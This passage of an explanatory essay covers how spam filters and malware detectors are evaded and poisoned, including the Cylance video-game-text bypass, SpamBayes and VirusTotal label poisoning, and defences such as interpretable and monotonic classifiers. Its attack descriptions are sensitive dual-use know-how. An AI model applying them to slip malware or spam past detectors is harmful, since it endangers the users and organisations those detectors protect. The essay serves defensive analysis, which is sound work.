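A score from *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) could help separate these causes. It measures how stable the explanation of one fixed input is from each version of a model to the next, and equals 1 if nothing changes. An engineer could compute it for versions that differ only in their random starting point, and again for successive monthly versions. Only the additional change in the monthly versions would be evidence that new data had an effect. A high score is not always desirable, because a faithful explanation has to change when the classifier starts to rely on different features.

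Instead of asking whether an old explanation still holds, one can explain the update itself. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract the old version's feature attributions from the new version's. For a linear classifier, their method gives

change in attribution = (new weight − old weight) × (feature's value − its typical value)

The comparison covered 45 pairs of models that differed in their settings but not in their training data. In five pairs, both versions had the same ten most important features. The settings that differed in those pairs appear to make no difference to the classifier, as when the software uses another search method to find the same neighbouring examples. The result is therefore a useful check that the method doesn't report changes that didn't happen, but it provides little information about real updates. The method also doesn't show why a weight changed.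 In the example with "click" and "offer", it would correctly show that "click" now counts for more, but not that a change in "offer" was the cause.

### If the tests are good, do the weights matter?

An operator could reply that nobody needs to read the weights if engineers retrain often, test every version and install only those that pass. The experiments by Berruz Chungata and colleagues support this, because retraining restored most of the lost accuracy without anyone interpreting a weight. A company can also check for negative flips without reading the weights. It can run both versions on its known malware, compare the results file by file, and reject the new version if it misses too many files that the old one caught.

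The reply is weaker for inputs that the tests don't contain. If every test message that contains "click" or "here" contains both, the tests can't show how a filter treats either word alone, but the two words' weights can. Good tests also need recent files with correct labels. Frequent retraining gives attackers more chances to plant misleading examples in the training data.

Even a firm with excellent tests has a reason to keep its classifier's old weights. A customer may ask in June why the firm refused her in March, and the firm has to explain the procedure it applied to her. If it has retrained the classifier since March and overwritten the old weights, it can no longer work out which changes in her data would have led to a different result.

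## Why does this matter more when someone is trying to get past the classifier?

Some people make inputs specifically to fool spam filters and malware detectors. Security researchers call such a person an *adversary*. The adversary chooses the new inputs, may supply some of the training data, and may need only one mistake to succeed. They can change an input so that the classifier misjudges it, which is called *evasion*, or plant training data so that the learner sets the wrong weights, which is called *poisoning*.

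Suppose a detector catches 99% of malware in a test. That figure is an average over files that somebody collected, and an adversary doesn't have to choose from the collection. If he makes 100 versions of a program, and each independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Real versions are not independent, so the detector may catch all 100 for the same reason, or the first may get through because the adversary has found the right change. The owner can't tell from the 99% figure which to expect. The adversary also loses little from failed attempts if nobody sees them. Saul and colleagues cite research that found that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them.

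The harm from a single mistake by the classifier depends on the attack. A spammer usually needs many messages to get through, but one piece of ransomware can lock a hospital's files. An attacker who finds a change that evades detection can also reuse it against every customer using the same classifier.

A weight that looks sensible gives little protection against someone trying to evade the classifier. In the Drebin detector trained on Android apps from 2014, Google's web address had a weight of −0.437 because it was more typical of legitimate apps. If a malicious app scores 0.4 above the threshold, adding the address brings it to 0.037 below, and the app passes although it is as harmful as before. The weight correctly summarises the training apps, but it doesn't show how easily a malware author can add the feature. Spam filters have the same weakness. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial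 Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites results suggesting that adding a fairly small number of words can get about half of blocked spam through a filter.

### Malware with text from a video game

CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product that used a neural network to score programs from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced that malware usually passed if it also contained harmless text from a video game. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* says they did not name the game. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that the score of WannaCry, the ransomware that crippled hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545.

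Reports differ on how often the bypass works. The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a success rate of about 85% for the malicious files tested, but only 50% in the vendor's internal tests. Press reports on Skylight's 384 files range from "over 83%" to "almost 90 percent". The warning doesn't describe the vendor's test, so it is hard to tell why that figure is so much lower. The CERT Coordination Center considered the difference unimportant because an attacker would need little effort in either case. The method also doesn't have to work every time if the attacker can check the result beforehand.

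BlackBerry Cylance, the vendor, objected that the bypass was not universal. It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. This is partly right, since the product still caught some of the altered files and had other defences, such as monitoring memory and scripts. But when Skylight's researchers ran altered malware on a machine protected by the product, the product did not stop it, according to Vice.

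The vendor had a fix by 21 July, three days after the announcement. The fix added controls to detect tampering with features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the particular text that Skylight had used, but was unsure whether it would stop similar tricks. It thought attackers could almost certainly still fool the model by manipulating the remaining features. It inferred this from neural networks that recognise faces and road scenes, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether files are as easy to manipulate.

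### Why did outsiders find it?

Skylight's researchers worked from a copy of BlackBerry Cylance's product, while the company had the weights, the training data and the engineers who built the model. The researchers told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

The weakness apparently arose because the vendor, to avoid false alarms, had made exceptions for certain legitimate programs, including the game, that the model might otherwise have flagged. In an ordinary test, these exceptions would have looked like an improvement because they reduced mistakes on harmless files. The test would have revealed the danger only if it had included malware with text from the game, and nobody had a reason to write such malware before the exception existed. The training messages in which "click" and "here"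 always occurred together had a similar gap.

The outsiders also had an easier task than the company. According to its chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, the model considered about 4 million features. An attacker has to find only one weakness, while the owner has to rule out weaknesses in every feature and combination of features. Skylight's researchers expected the search to take weeks or months until they learned of the exceptions, which suggested where to look. Like the researchers who noticed "$350,000 per bathroom" in the apartment model, they were looking for a way to mislead the model rather than trying to understand all of it.

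The vendor may still have looked for such weaknesses. Permeh told Vice that the company invested heavily in research on attacks, and conceded that the model might have overestimated how strongly some features indicated a good file.

### Poisoning a spam filter with spam

An adversary who can influence training can create a weakness instead of finding one. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how to do this to SpamBayes, a filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives. The attacker only sends emails, which the organisation correctly labels as spam.

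SpamBayes starts by giving each word a score between 0 and 1:

word score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "budget" occurs in 5 spam messages (0.1%) and 50 legitimate ones (1%). Its score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. If 101 attack messages containing "budget" then arrive, the word occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.1%. Its score rises to about 0.68, a sign of spam. The same attack hardly affects a common word. If a word occurs in 1,000 spam messages and 2,000 legitimate ones, its score rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. SpamBayes also adjusts the scores of rare words towards a preset value, which this example ignores.

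The researchers filled their attack messages with tens of thousands of ordinary words. When these messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Attackers do this to make the filter so annoying that people switch it off and see the spam. The messages were so long that 1% understates the size of the attack. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail together.

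A second attack targeted a single future e-mail, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words it will contain and sends spam with those words. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly, adding 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000 changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target messages.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message, and rejects the message from the training data if it causes too many extra mistakes on known mail. The defence caught every message from the first kind of attack and did not reject any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not distinguish the second kind of attack from ordinary spam, because the attack messages had little effect on known mail and the e-mail they targeted had not arrived yet.

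A filter short enough to read can also be poisoned. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes a text-message filter with only 48 word features. An attack on how it treats the word "send" needed ten changes, affecting 0.9% of the training messages. But the attacker had to delete or duplicate training messages, which requires more access than sending spam.

### Five planted apps

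Malware detectors also learn from labels, which their developers often take from VirusTotal, a service that shows the verdicts of dozens of antivirus programs. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) examined what happens if an attacker gets those programs to flag harmless apps. They uploaded 160 harmless apps altered for this purpose, and an average of 13 of the 62 antivirus programs flagged each one. To avoid contaminating other people's data, they then had the apps deleted from VirusTotal and simulated the rest of the attack.

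In the simulation, the researchers added variants of the TikTok app, labelled as malware, to a training set of about 33,000 apps. They wanted the detector to flag the real TikTok app and otherwise work normally. The table shows the effect of five variants, or 0.015% of the training set, on three detectors that use Drebin's features. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless apps that a detector flags. The researchers set each detector's threshold to produce a chosen rate.

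| Detector | False positive rate | Malware caught before | Malware caught after | Runs in which it flagged TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| linear | 1% | 92.5% | 92.1% | 100% |
| decision trees | 1% | 96.6% | 96.5% | 100% |
| neural network | 1% | 90.4% | 89.9% | 80% |
| linear | 0.1% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 0% |
| decision trees | 0.1% | 88.2% | 83.4% | 0% |
| neural network | 0.1% | 51.9% | 54.2% | 60% |

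At the 1% setting, the linear detector flagged TikTok every time, and a developer who checked its overall detection rate would have noticed almost nothing. At the stricter 0.1% setting, it never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 planted variants, but it also missed more than 40% of malware. Lan and colleagues attacked only one app with these detectors, and five variants might not be enough for other apps.

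An adversary may want malware to get past the classifier. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) altered malicious programs to evade detection and added some of them to a classifier's training data with the wrong label. When these mislabeled programs made up 0.5% of the data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

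*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) reports a smaller effect on malware in general. With 2.85% of the training data poisoned, detection fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. Much of this loss may have come from the threshold, which rose from 0.60 to 0.79 when the detector was retrained. False positives also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the detector ranked malware above harmless files almost as well as before. A company that noticed could recover some of the loss by lowering the threshold.

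The poisoned files did no harm when they were correctly labelled. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) still treats correctly labelled files as the threat, on the grounds that a company receives too many files to check each one for subtle changes. Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter that screens files before training, which stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, but lightly altered files had done the most damage. The filter also discarded 15.5% of the clean data, which could include new malware that the detector needs to learn from.

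### A thousand false alarms

A false positive rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms for every million harmless files. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, that is 83 hours, or about two weeks of work for one person. A company can reduce the number of false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more malware. Lan and colleagues measured detection rates without poisoning, and the next table applies those rates to a million harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones.

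| Detector | False positive rate | False alarms | Malware missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| linear | 1% | 10,000 | 76 | 8% |
| linear | 0.1% | 1,000 | 399 | 38% |
| decision trees | 1% | 10,000 | 35 | 9% |
| decision trees | 0.1% | 1,000 | 148 | 46% |

Even with the better detector and the stricter threshold, more than half of the alarms are false. Poisoning the training data can add more false alarms. When Lan and colleagues set the linear detector to catch 95% of malware, poisoning 1% of the harmless training apps raised its false positive rate from 1.7% to 2.2%, which is 5,000 more false alarms per million harmless files.

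Language models don't remove this problem by themselves. Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro reports of what programs did when they ran. It caught 96.2% of malware but also flagged 8.8% of harmless programs, which would mean 88,000 false alarms per million harmless files. The full Trident system had a false positive rate of 0.03%, or 300 false alarms per million.

An analyst judging an alarm needs to know how often harmless programs behave the same way. Gemini mistakenly flagged a harmless program partly because it changed the computer's proxy settings, which control how the computer connects to the internet. This sounds suspicious, and an analyst who read only the explanation might agree with the alarm. But when the researchers turned the behaviour into a rule and tested it on 7,006 harmless programs, it matched 158 of them, or 2.3%. At that rate, it would match more than 22,000 in a million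 harmless programs.

The analyst therefore needs to know how often harmless files have the same feature, which can't be learned from a weight or a feature attribution. It also helps to know who published the file. This file had a valid digital signature, and none of VirusTotal's scanners had flagged it. When a feature points towards "harmless", the analyst mainly needs to know whether an attacker could have added it. The Sandia analysts could find some of these facts without opening an explanation.

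The quickest way to fix a false alarm is to add an exception for the program, but as the Cylance case showed, this can let malware through if an attacker can imitate whatever the exception matches.

### Should the weights be secret?

Burrell listed deliberate secrecy as one source of opacity, and there is a good argument for secrecy in security. Software can quickly find the smallest change that reverses a linear classifier's output, so publishing the weights would spare attackers the search. Restricting access to a product can also deter people. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, told SearchSecurity that his team had also tried to get a competitor's product, but chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download.

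The same example can also be used to argue against secrecy. Ashkenazy's team intended to publish what they found, and a criminal group might have tried harder than they did to get the competitor's product. If a vendor makes its classifier difficult to study, it may keep out auditors who have a week to spare but only delay attackers who expect to make money. Ashkenazy thought BlackBerry Cylance would probably make its product harder to analyse after the incident, which would also have made it harder for outsiders to check the fix.

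Secret weights also don't protect against every attack. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning by an adversary who knows nothing about a detector's features, weights or training data, and can influence only the antivirus labels used to train it. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets and trained eight detectors on the poisoned data. On average, the detectors misclassified 92% of the targets, while their average F1 on other files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. The best of six defences reduced the attack's success rate only to 82%.

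These results come from a controlled setting with 13 antivirus programs. On VirusTotal itself, Yang and colleagues confirmed that an adversary could get harmless files labelled as malicious, but they found only a potential risk of malicious files being labelled as harmless. The attack still shows that a company can hide its entire specification and remain vulnerable through its source of labels.

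Cryptographers usually publish their methods and keep secret only a short key, which they can replace if it leaks. A classifier has no such key. A vendor can retrain it to get new weights, but the same evasion method may still work if the new version relies on the same easily added features.

People also disagree about when to publish a weakness. Skylight announced its findings before telling BlackBerry Cylance, so customers knew about the weakness for several days before they had a fix. Ashkenazy argued that it was not a software vulnerability in the usual sense, and the company replied that it encourages researchers to contact it directly. Skylight withheld some details to prevent abuse, as SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports, and later gave the company the technical information. Telling the company first would probably have led to the same fix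 with less risk to customers, although the publicity may have made the company act faster.

A vendor that doesn't want to publish its weights could give the full specification to independent testers under a confidentiality agreement, ask them to get malware past the classifier, and publish how often they succeeded. The Court of Justice chose a similar compromise for credit scoring when it required firms to show disputed trade secrets to an authority or court. The testers could find faults like the one in CylancePROTECT, but they could not prove that none remained. A vendor may be able to rule out one kind of evasion by designing the classifier so that added content can never make malware look harmless.

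## Can a classifier be built so that its description tells what it will do?

Most of the classifiers described so far are hard to predict partly because their developers aimed mainly for accuracy. A developer can also require a classifier to be short enough to read, or to have some property on every possible input.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should train *interpretable* models instead of adding explanation software to black boxes. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is restricted in form so that people can use it or so that it fits what they know about the subject. The right restriction depends on the field, but for data in tables it is often a limit on the number of features.

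### A classifier on a card

A *scoring system* is a linear classifier with few features and small whole-number weights, so that a person can apply it without a computer. Here is an invented one for phishing e-mails.

| Feature | Points |
| --- | --- |
| the sender's domain is less than a month old | 3 |
| a link leads somewhere other than its text suggests | 2 |
| the message asks for a password | 2 |
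| the sender is in the address book | −3 |
| **Flag the message if the total is at least** | **4** |

A stranger's message that asks for a password and has a misleading link gets 2 + 2 = 4 points, so the card flags it. If the sender were in the address book, the total would be 1 and the message would pass.

A reader can also work out what the card will do with any message. It flags a stranger's message if it has at least two of the three warning signs, because any two add up to at least 4 and none is worth more than 3 alone. It flags a known sender's message only if it has all three, which total 7, leaving 4 after the 3 subtracted for a known sender. These two rules cover all 16 combinations of features, but nobody could summarise Burrell's 1,899 word weights this way.

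A reader of the card can therefore tell how it will classify any message next month by checking four facts about the message, but she can't tell how often the card will be wrong.

### Rudin's case

Rudin says it is a myth that a more accurate model must be harder to understand. She argues that complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones when the data have naturally meaningful features and analysts prepare the data well. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models led to larger gains, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. The most accurate models her team found used few features.

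Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. According to Rudin, three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests equally well. They also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries independently has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, the chance of at least one error is

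1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73

Rudin also objects to explaining black boxes at all. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. If it matches on only 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. This is a good argument against software that imitates a whole classifier with a simpler one, but it doesn't apply to every partial explanation. In the four-word spam filter discussed earlier, the presence of "click" and the absence of "meeting" guarantee the verdict. This explanation is exactly true even though it leaves out most of the filter.

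### What does a readable model cost?

Recent studies of tabular data mostly find that interpretable classifiers are slightly less accurate than black boxes. Many of these studies use *additive models*, which have a separate curve for each feature that a user can inspect. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work in which a modern additive model was about as accurate as leading black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a gap in *AUC*, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Its black box had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model. The study treats this difference as a real loss, and concludes that using the black box with explanations gave up little of what the additive model would have shown. Rudin's objection that explanations are wrong for some inputs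 still applies to that combination.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models can lose more accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of many features. They can also be hard to read, even though they are labelled "interpretable". Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that popular versions learn such irregular shapes that a user can't check them against what she knows. Koike allowed only simple hill-like shapes for pairs of features and still matched standard additive models on six data sets, so some of the complexity may be unnecessary.

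Malware is a harder test for Rudin's claim. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared detectors on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured its performance from July 2022 to December 2024. A linear detector like Drebin had an F1 of 30.5%, compared with 38.1% for boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and 48.1% for the best neural network. The linear detector did much worse than the others, and it wasn't readable either, because it had 10,000 weights, one for each feature.

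Experts may be able to shorten the list of features first. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, chose 40 features of Windows programs by hand, such as the number of sections in the file. A random forest using those 40 had an AUC of 94.6%, compared with 96.2% for one using the EMBER data set's several thousand features. This supports Rudin's view that a few well-chosen features can provide most of a classifier's performance. But a random forest is still too long to read, and neither group tested anything as short as the phishing card. Rudin could also object that both comparisons used fixed data, whereas she expects people to read a model, improve the features and train it again.

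### Two lines of algebra

A classifier doesn't have to be readable for someone to know one thing about all its future verdicts. Suppose an attacker can increase some features of an input, for instance by adding words or code, but can't decrease any. Write x for the original features and x′ for the altered ones. If no feature that the attacker can increase has a negative weight, then

score after − score before = w₁(x₁′ − x₁) + w₂(x₂′ − x₂) + …

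≥ 0

A classifier is *monotonic* in certain features if increasing them can never lower its score. When an attacker adds content, the change in score is the sum of each feature's increase multiplied by its weight. Features the attacker can't change contribute 0, and the others have weights of at least 0, so adding content can never lower the score.

The phishing card has this property if spammers can't get into the recipient's address book, because the address-book feature is the only one with a negative weight. A program can check a linear classifier with 10,000 features from the signs of the weights alone, without anyone having to understand how the weights combine or know anything about next month's data. The 2014 version of Drebin would fail the check because Google's web address had a negative weight. CylancePROTECT gave malware a better score for containing words from a video game,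 which a classifier that was monotonic in the text it read could not have done.

### Five properties and a search for counterexamples

Boosted trees have no list of weights with signs to check, and attackers can do more than add things. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) developed a way to train classifiers to guarantee five global properties. A *global* property holds for every input, so it remains true when the data change. Most earlier methods guaranteed a property only near particular inputs, such as those in a test set.

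| Property | What is true of every input |
| --- | --- |
| monotonicity | increasing a chosen feature never lowers the score (or, for other features, never raises it) |
| stability | changing one chosen feature by any amount moves the score by no more than a set limit |
| high confidence | if the classifier is at least 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing a cheap feature can't make it pass |
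| redundancy | changing cheap features from only one group can't make such an input pass |
| small neighbourhood | small changes to any of the features move the score only a little |

A "cheap" feature is one that an attacker can alter without much time or money, such as the number of links in a tweet.

Their classifier is a collection of rules with a number attached to each, and its score is the sum of the numbers for the rules that apply. One of their examples detects *cryptojacking*, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. A rule might add −1.99 to the score if the site doesn't use WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and runs at most one background task. Training alternates between improving the classifier and repairing it:

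1. The program adds a small decision tree, written as rules, to make the classifier more accurate.
2. A verifier searches for a pair of inputs that violates one of the properties.
3. If the verifier finds a pair, the program adjusts the classifier under the condition that this pair must obey the property, and the verifier searches again.
4. If the verifier proves that there is no such pair, the program adds the next tree.

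In the cryptojacking example, the score was never supposed to fall as the number of background tasks rose. The verifier found that a site with one task scored higher than an otherwise identical site with three. The program then added a constraint that the numbers making up the one-task site's score total no more than those making up the three-task site's score, and retrained the classifier.

The verifier can cover infinitely many inputs because the rules only compare features with fixed cut-offs. Two inputs on the same side of every cut-off get the same score, so the verifier has a finite number of cases to consider, and it can rule out many of them at once. The search can still take very long in the worst case, as can answering the hard questions about networks discussed earlier, and these classifiers had at most ten trees.

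Chen and colleagues tested the method on cryptojacking sites (7 features), Twitter accounts that send spam (15 features), and spam links on Twitter (25 features). Each cell below gives the share of malicious cases caught, then the false positive rate.

| Classifier | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| boosted trees, no guarantee | 100% / 0.3% | 87.0% / 2.3% | 99.0% / 1.5% |
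| boosted trees, monotonic | 99.8% / 0.3% | 86.7% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 1.7% |
| linear, no negative weights | 97.7% / 0.2% | 70.1% / 2.4% | 93.2% / 18.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, monotonic | 100% / 0.3% | 83.2% / 3.2% | 96.3% / 3.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, combined properties | 100% / 3.2% | 81.6% / 2.4% | |

The last row shows a cryptojacking classifier with four of the properties and a spam account classifier with all five. Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest. That seems fair for spam accounts, where the share caught fell by 5.4 percentage points in return for five guarantees. For cryptojacking, the false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%, which would mean about 29,000 more false alarms per million harmless sites. However, the test set had only about 600 harmless sites, so the increase was from about 2 false alarms to about 19.

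These data sets are also a small test of Rudin's claim, because they have few features and most have plain meanings. The linear classifier did nearly as well as the trees on cryptojacking but much worse on the other two. Part of the gap may come from the ban on negative weights, which seems to have applied to every feature of the linear classifier but only to selected features of the monotonic trees.

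### Someone has to choose the property

Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum to decide which features were cheap to change. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those with longer names cost $298. Accounts with more followers also cost more. The researchers therefore required that gaining followers never make an account look more suspicious to the classifier, so that a spammer would have to pay to make an account look less suspicious.

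This choice depends on market prices. If followers became cheap, the proof would still be correct, but the same property would help spammers, because buying followers could never make the classifier more likely to flag them.

How much a property guarantees also depends on the numbers in it. For the Twitter data, the stability limit was 8, so changing one cheap feature could lower the score by up to 8. On the usual scale for such classifiers, an account rated 98% likely to be malicious scores about 3.9 above the threshold. The stability property alone would therefore allow a single cheap change to get that account through. It protects only accounts rated more than 99.9% likely to be malicious. The high confidence property is more useful here because it directly rules out this kind of evasion.

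A simpler defence is to drop the features that are cheap for an attacker to change, but this can lower the detection rate. On spam links, trees that didn't use the cheap features caught 79.9% of the spam. The classifier with the high confidence property caught 97.6%, because it could still use those features when it was less sure.

### Monotonic detectors with thousands of features

Monotonicity reduced the boosted trees' performance very little on the Twitter data, where it applied to 6 of 15 features in one case and 7 of 25 in another. It reduces performance much more if a detector can't count anything as evidence that an app is harmless. Suppose a malicious app can send text messages and read contacts, and a harmless messaging app can do both and also use the camera. A detector whose malware score can only rise with each of these features must score the harmless app at least as high as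 the malicious one, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the messaging app.

Herzog and colleagues measured this cost by training detectors with and without the restriction. MalSets is the name of their own monotonic detector.

| Type of detector | F1, unrestricted | F1, monotonic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| linear | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| ordinary neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% |
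| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% |

They then simulated attackers who added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. An attacker who knew the model got at least 96% of detected malware past each of the unrestricted detectors in the table, but none of the attacks got any past the monotonic detectors.

With negative weights banned only in the neural network's final layer, the attacker still succeeded every time, because the earlier layers could turn an added feature into a lower number before it reached the final sum. Banning negative weights in every layer stopped the attacks but reduced F1 to 13.1%.

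MalSets avoids some of that loss. A language-processing program turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small network turns that list into 200 new numbers. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest number that any of the app's features produced, then computes a weighted sum of these maximums with no negative weights. If a malicious app's features produce 0.9 and 0.2 in some position, the maximum is 0.9. Added code that produces 0.4 leaves the maximum unchanged, and code that produces 1.1 raises it, but nothing the attacker adds can lower it. The small network can therefore have negative weights without weakening the guarantee.

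MalSets works from the names of features, so it can also use features that didn't exist when it was trained. This matters on these data because 85% of the distinct features in the test period never occurred in the training year.

MalSets guarantees that adding code won't lower an app's score, and it did about as well as boosted trees without that guarantee. The result is encouraging, although it comes from one data set and from the detector's developers. MalSets is much harder to read than a linear classifier, but an engineer who can't explain any of its verdicts can still rely on the guarantee.

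### From features to files

The guarantee is about feature values, and adding content to a file can lower some of them. Suppose one of a detector's features is the share of a program's bytes that have a certain value. If 100 of 1,000 bytes have it, the share is 10%. An attacker can lower the share to 5% by appending 1,000 bytes with other values.

Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector is safe from a given set of changes if none of the changes can lower a feature and the classifier is monotonic in every feature. They also tested monotonic boosted trees on EMBER, where the first condition does not hold because some features are shares of bytes, which shrink when other bytes are added. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs. The monotonic trees resisted all eight attacks for 73.5% of the programs, compared with 75.0% for ordinary boosted trees. The restriction also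 reduced AUC from 97.5% to 92.7%.

With the 40 hand-picked features, the monotonic trees resisted every attack, but their AUC was 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for ordinary trees. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest the best compromise. It was much better at detection than the monotonic trees and resisted the attacks in 98.5% of cases. That figure comes from tests rather than a proof, so a new attack might succeed more often.

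Designers can sometimes repair a feature instead of dropping it. An attacker may replace a call to the Windows function CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx, which lowers the first function's count by 1 and raises the second's by 1, so their sum stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues built a network that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It had an AUC of 93.0% and resisted the attacks in 96.0% of cases, but it protects only against the kinds of change it learned from.

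Even with suitable features, monotonicity doesn't protect against an attacker who removes or disguises the malicious parts. Herzog and colleagues left such attacks out of their tests. An attacker who has the source code can make these changes more easily than one who has bought finished malware.

### A guarantee is not a correct verdict

A classifier that gives every input the same score satisfies all five of Chen and colleagues' properties but is useless. The neural network with an F1 of 13.1% is a less extreme case. Attackers never evaded it by adding code, but this result counts only malware that it detected before the code was added, and attackers had no need to change the malware that it missed.

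For the same reason, a proof can't replace tests on recent data. Chen and colleagues split their data at random rather than by date, so their accuracy figures may be too high. The guarantees still hold for inputs from any period.

Such proofs apply only to one set of weights. If an operator retrains a classifier and the new weights may break the property, someone has to prove it again. For a linear classifier, this means checking the signs of the weights. Chen and colleagues' training, including the proofs, took a median of 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, whereas training ordinary trees took about a minute. Three days is practical for a company that retrains monthly but not for one that retrains daily. MalSets needs no new proof because its form makes the classifier monotonic whatever weights the learner chooses.

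Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned training data can still change those weights. Monotonicity could then extend the resulting errors to other apps. If planted examples caused a monotonic detector to flag the real TikTok app, the detector would also have to flag every other app that had all of TikTok's features.
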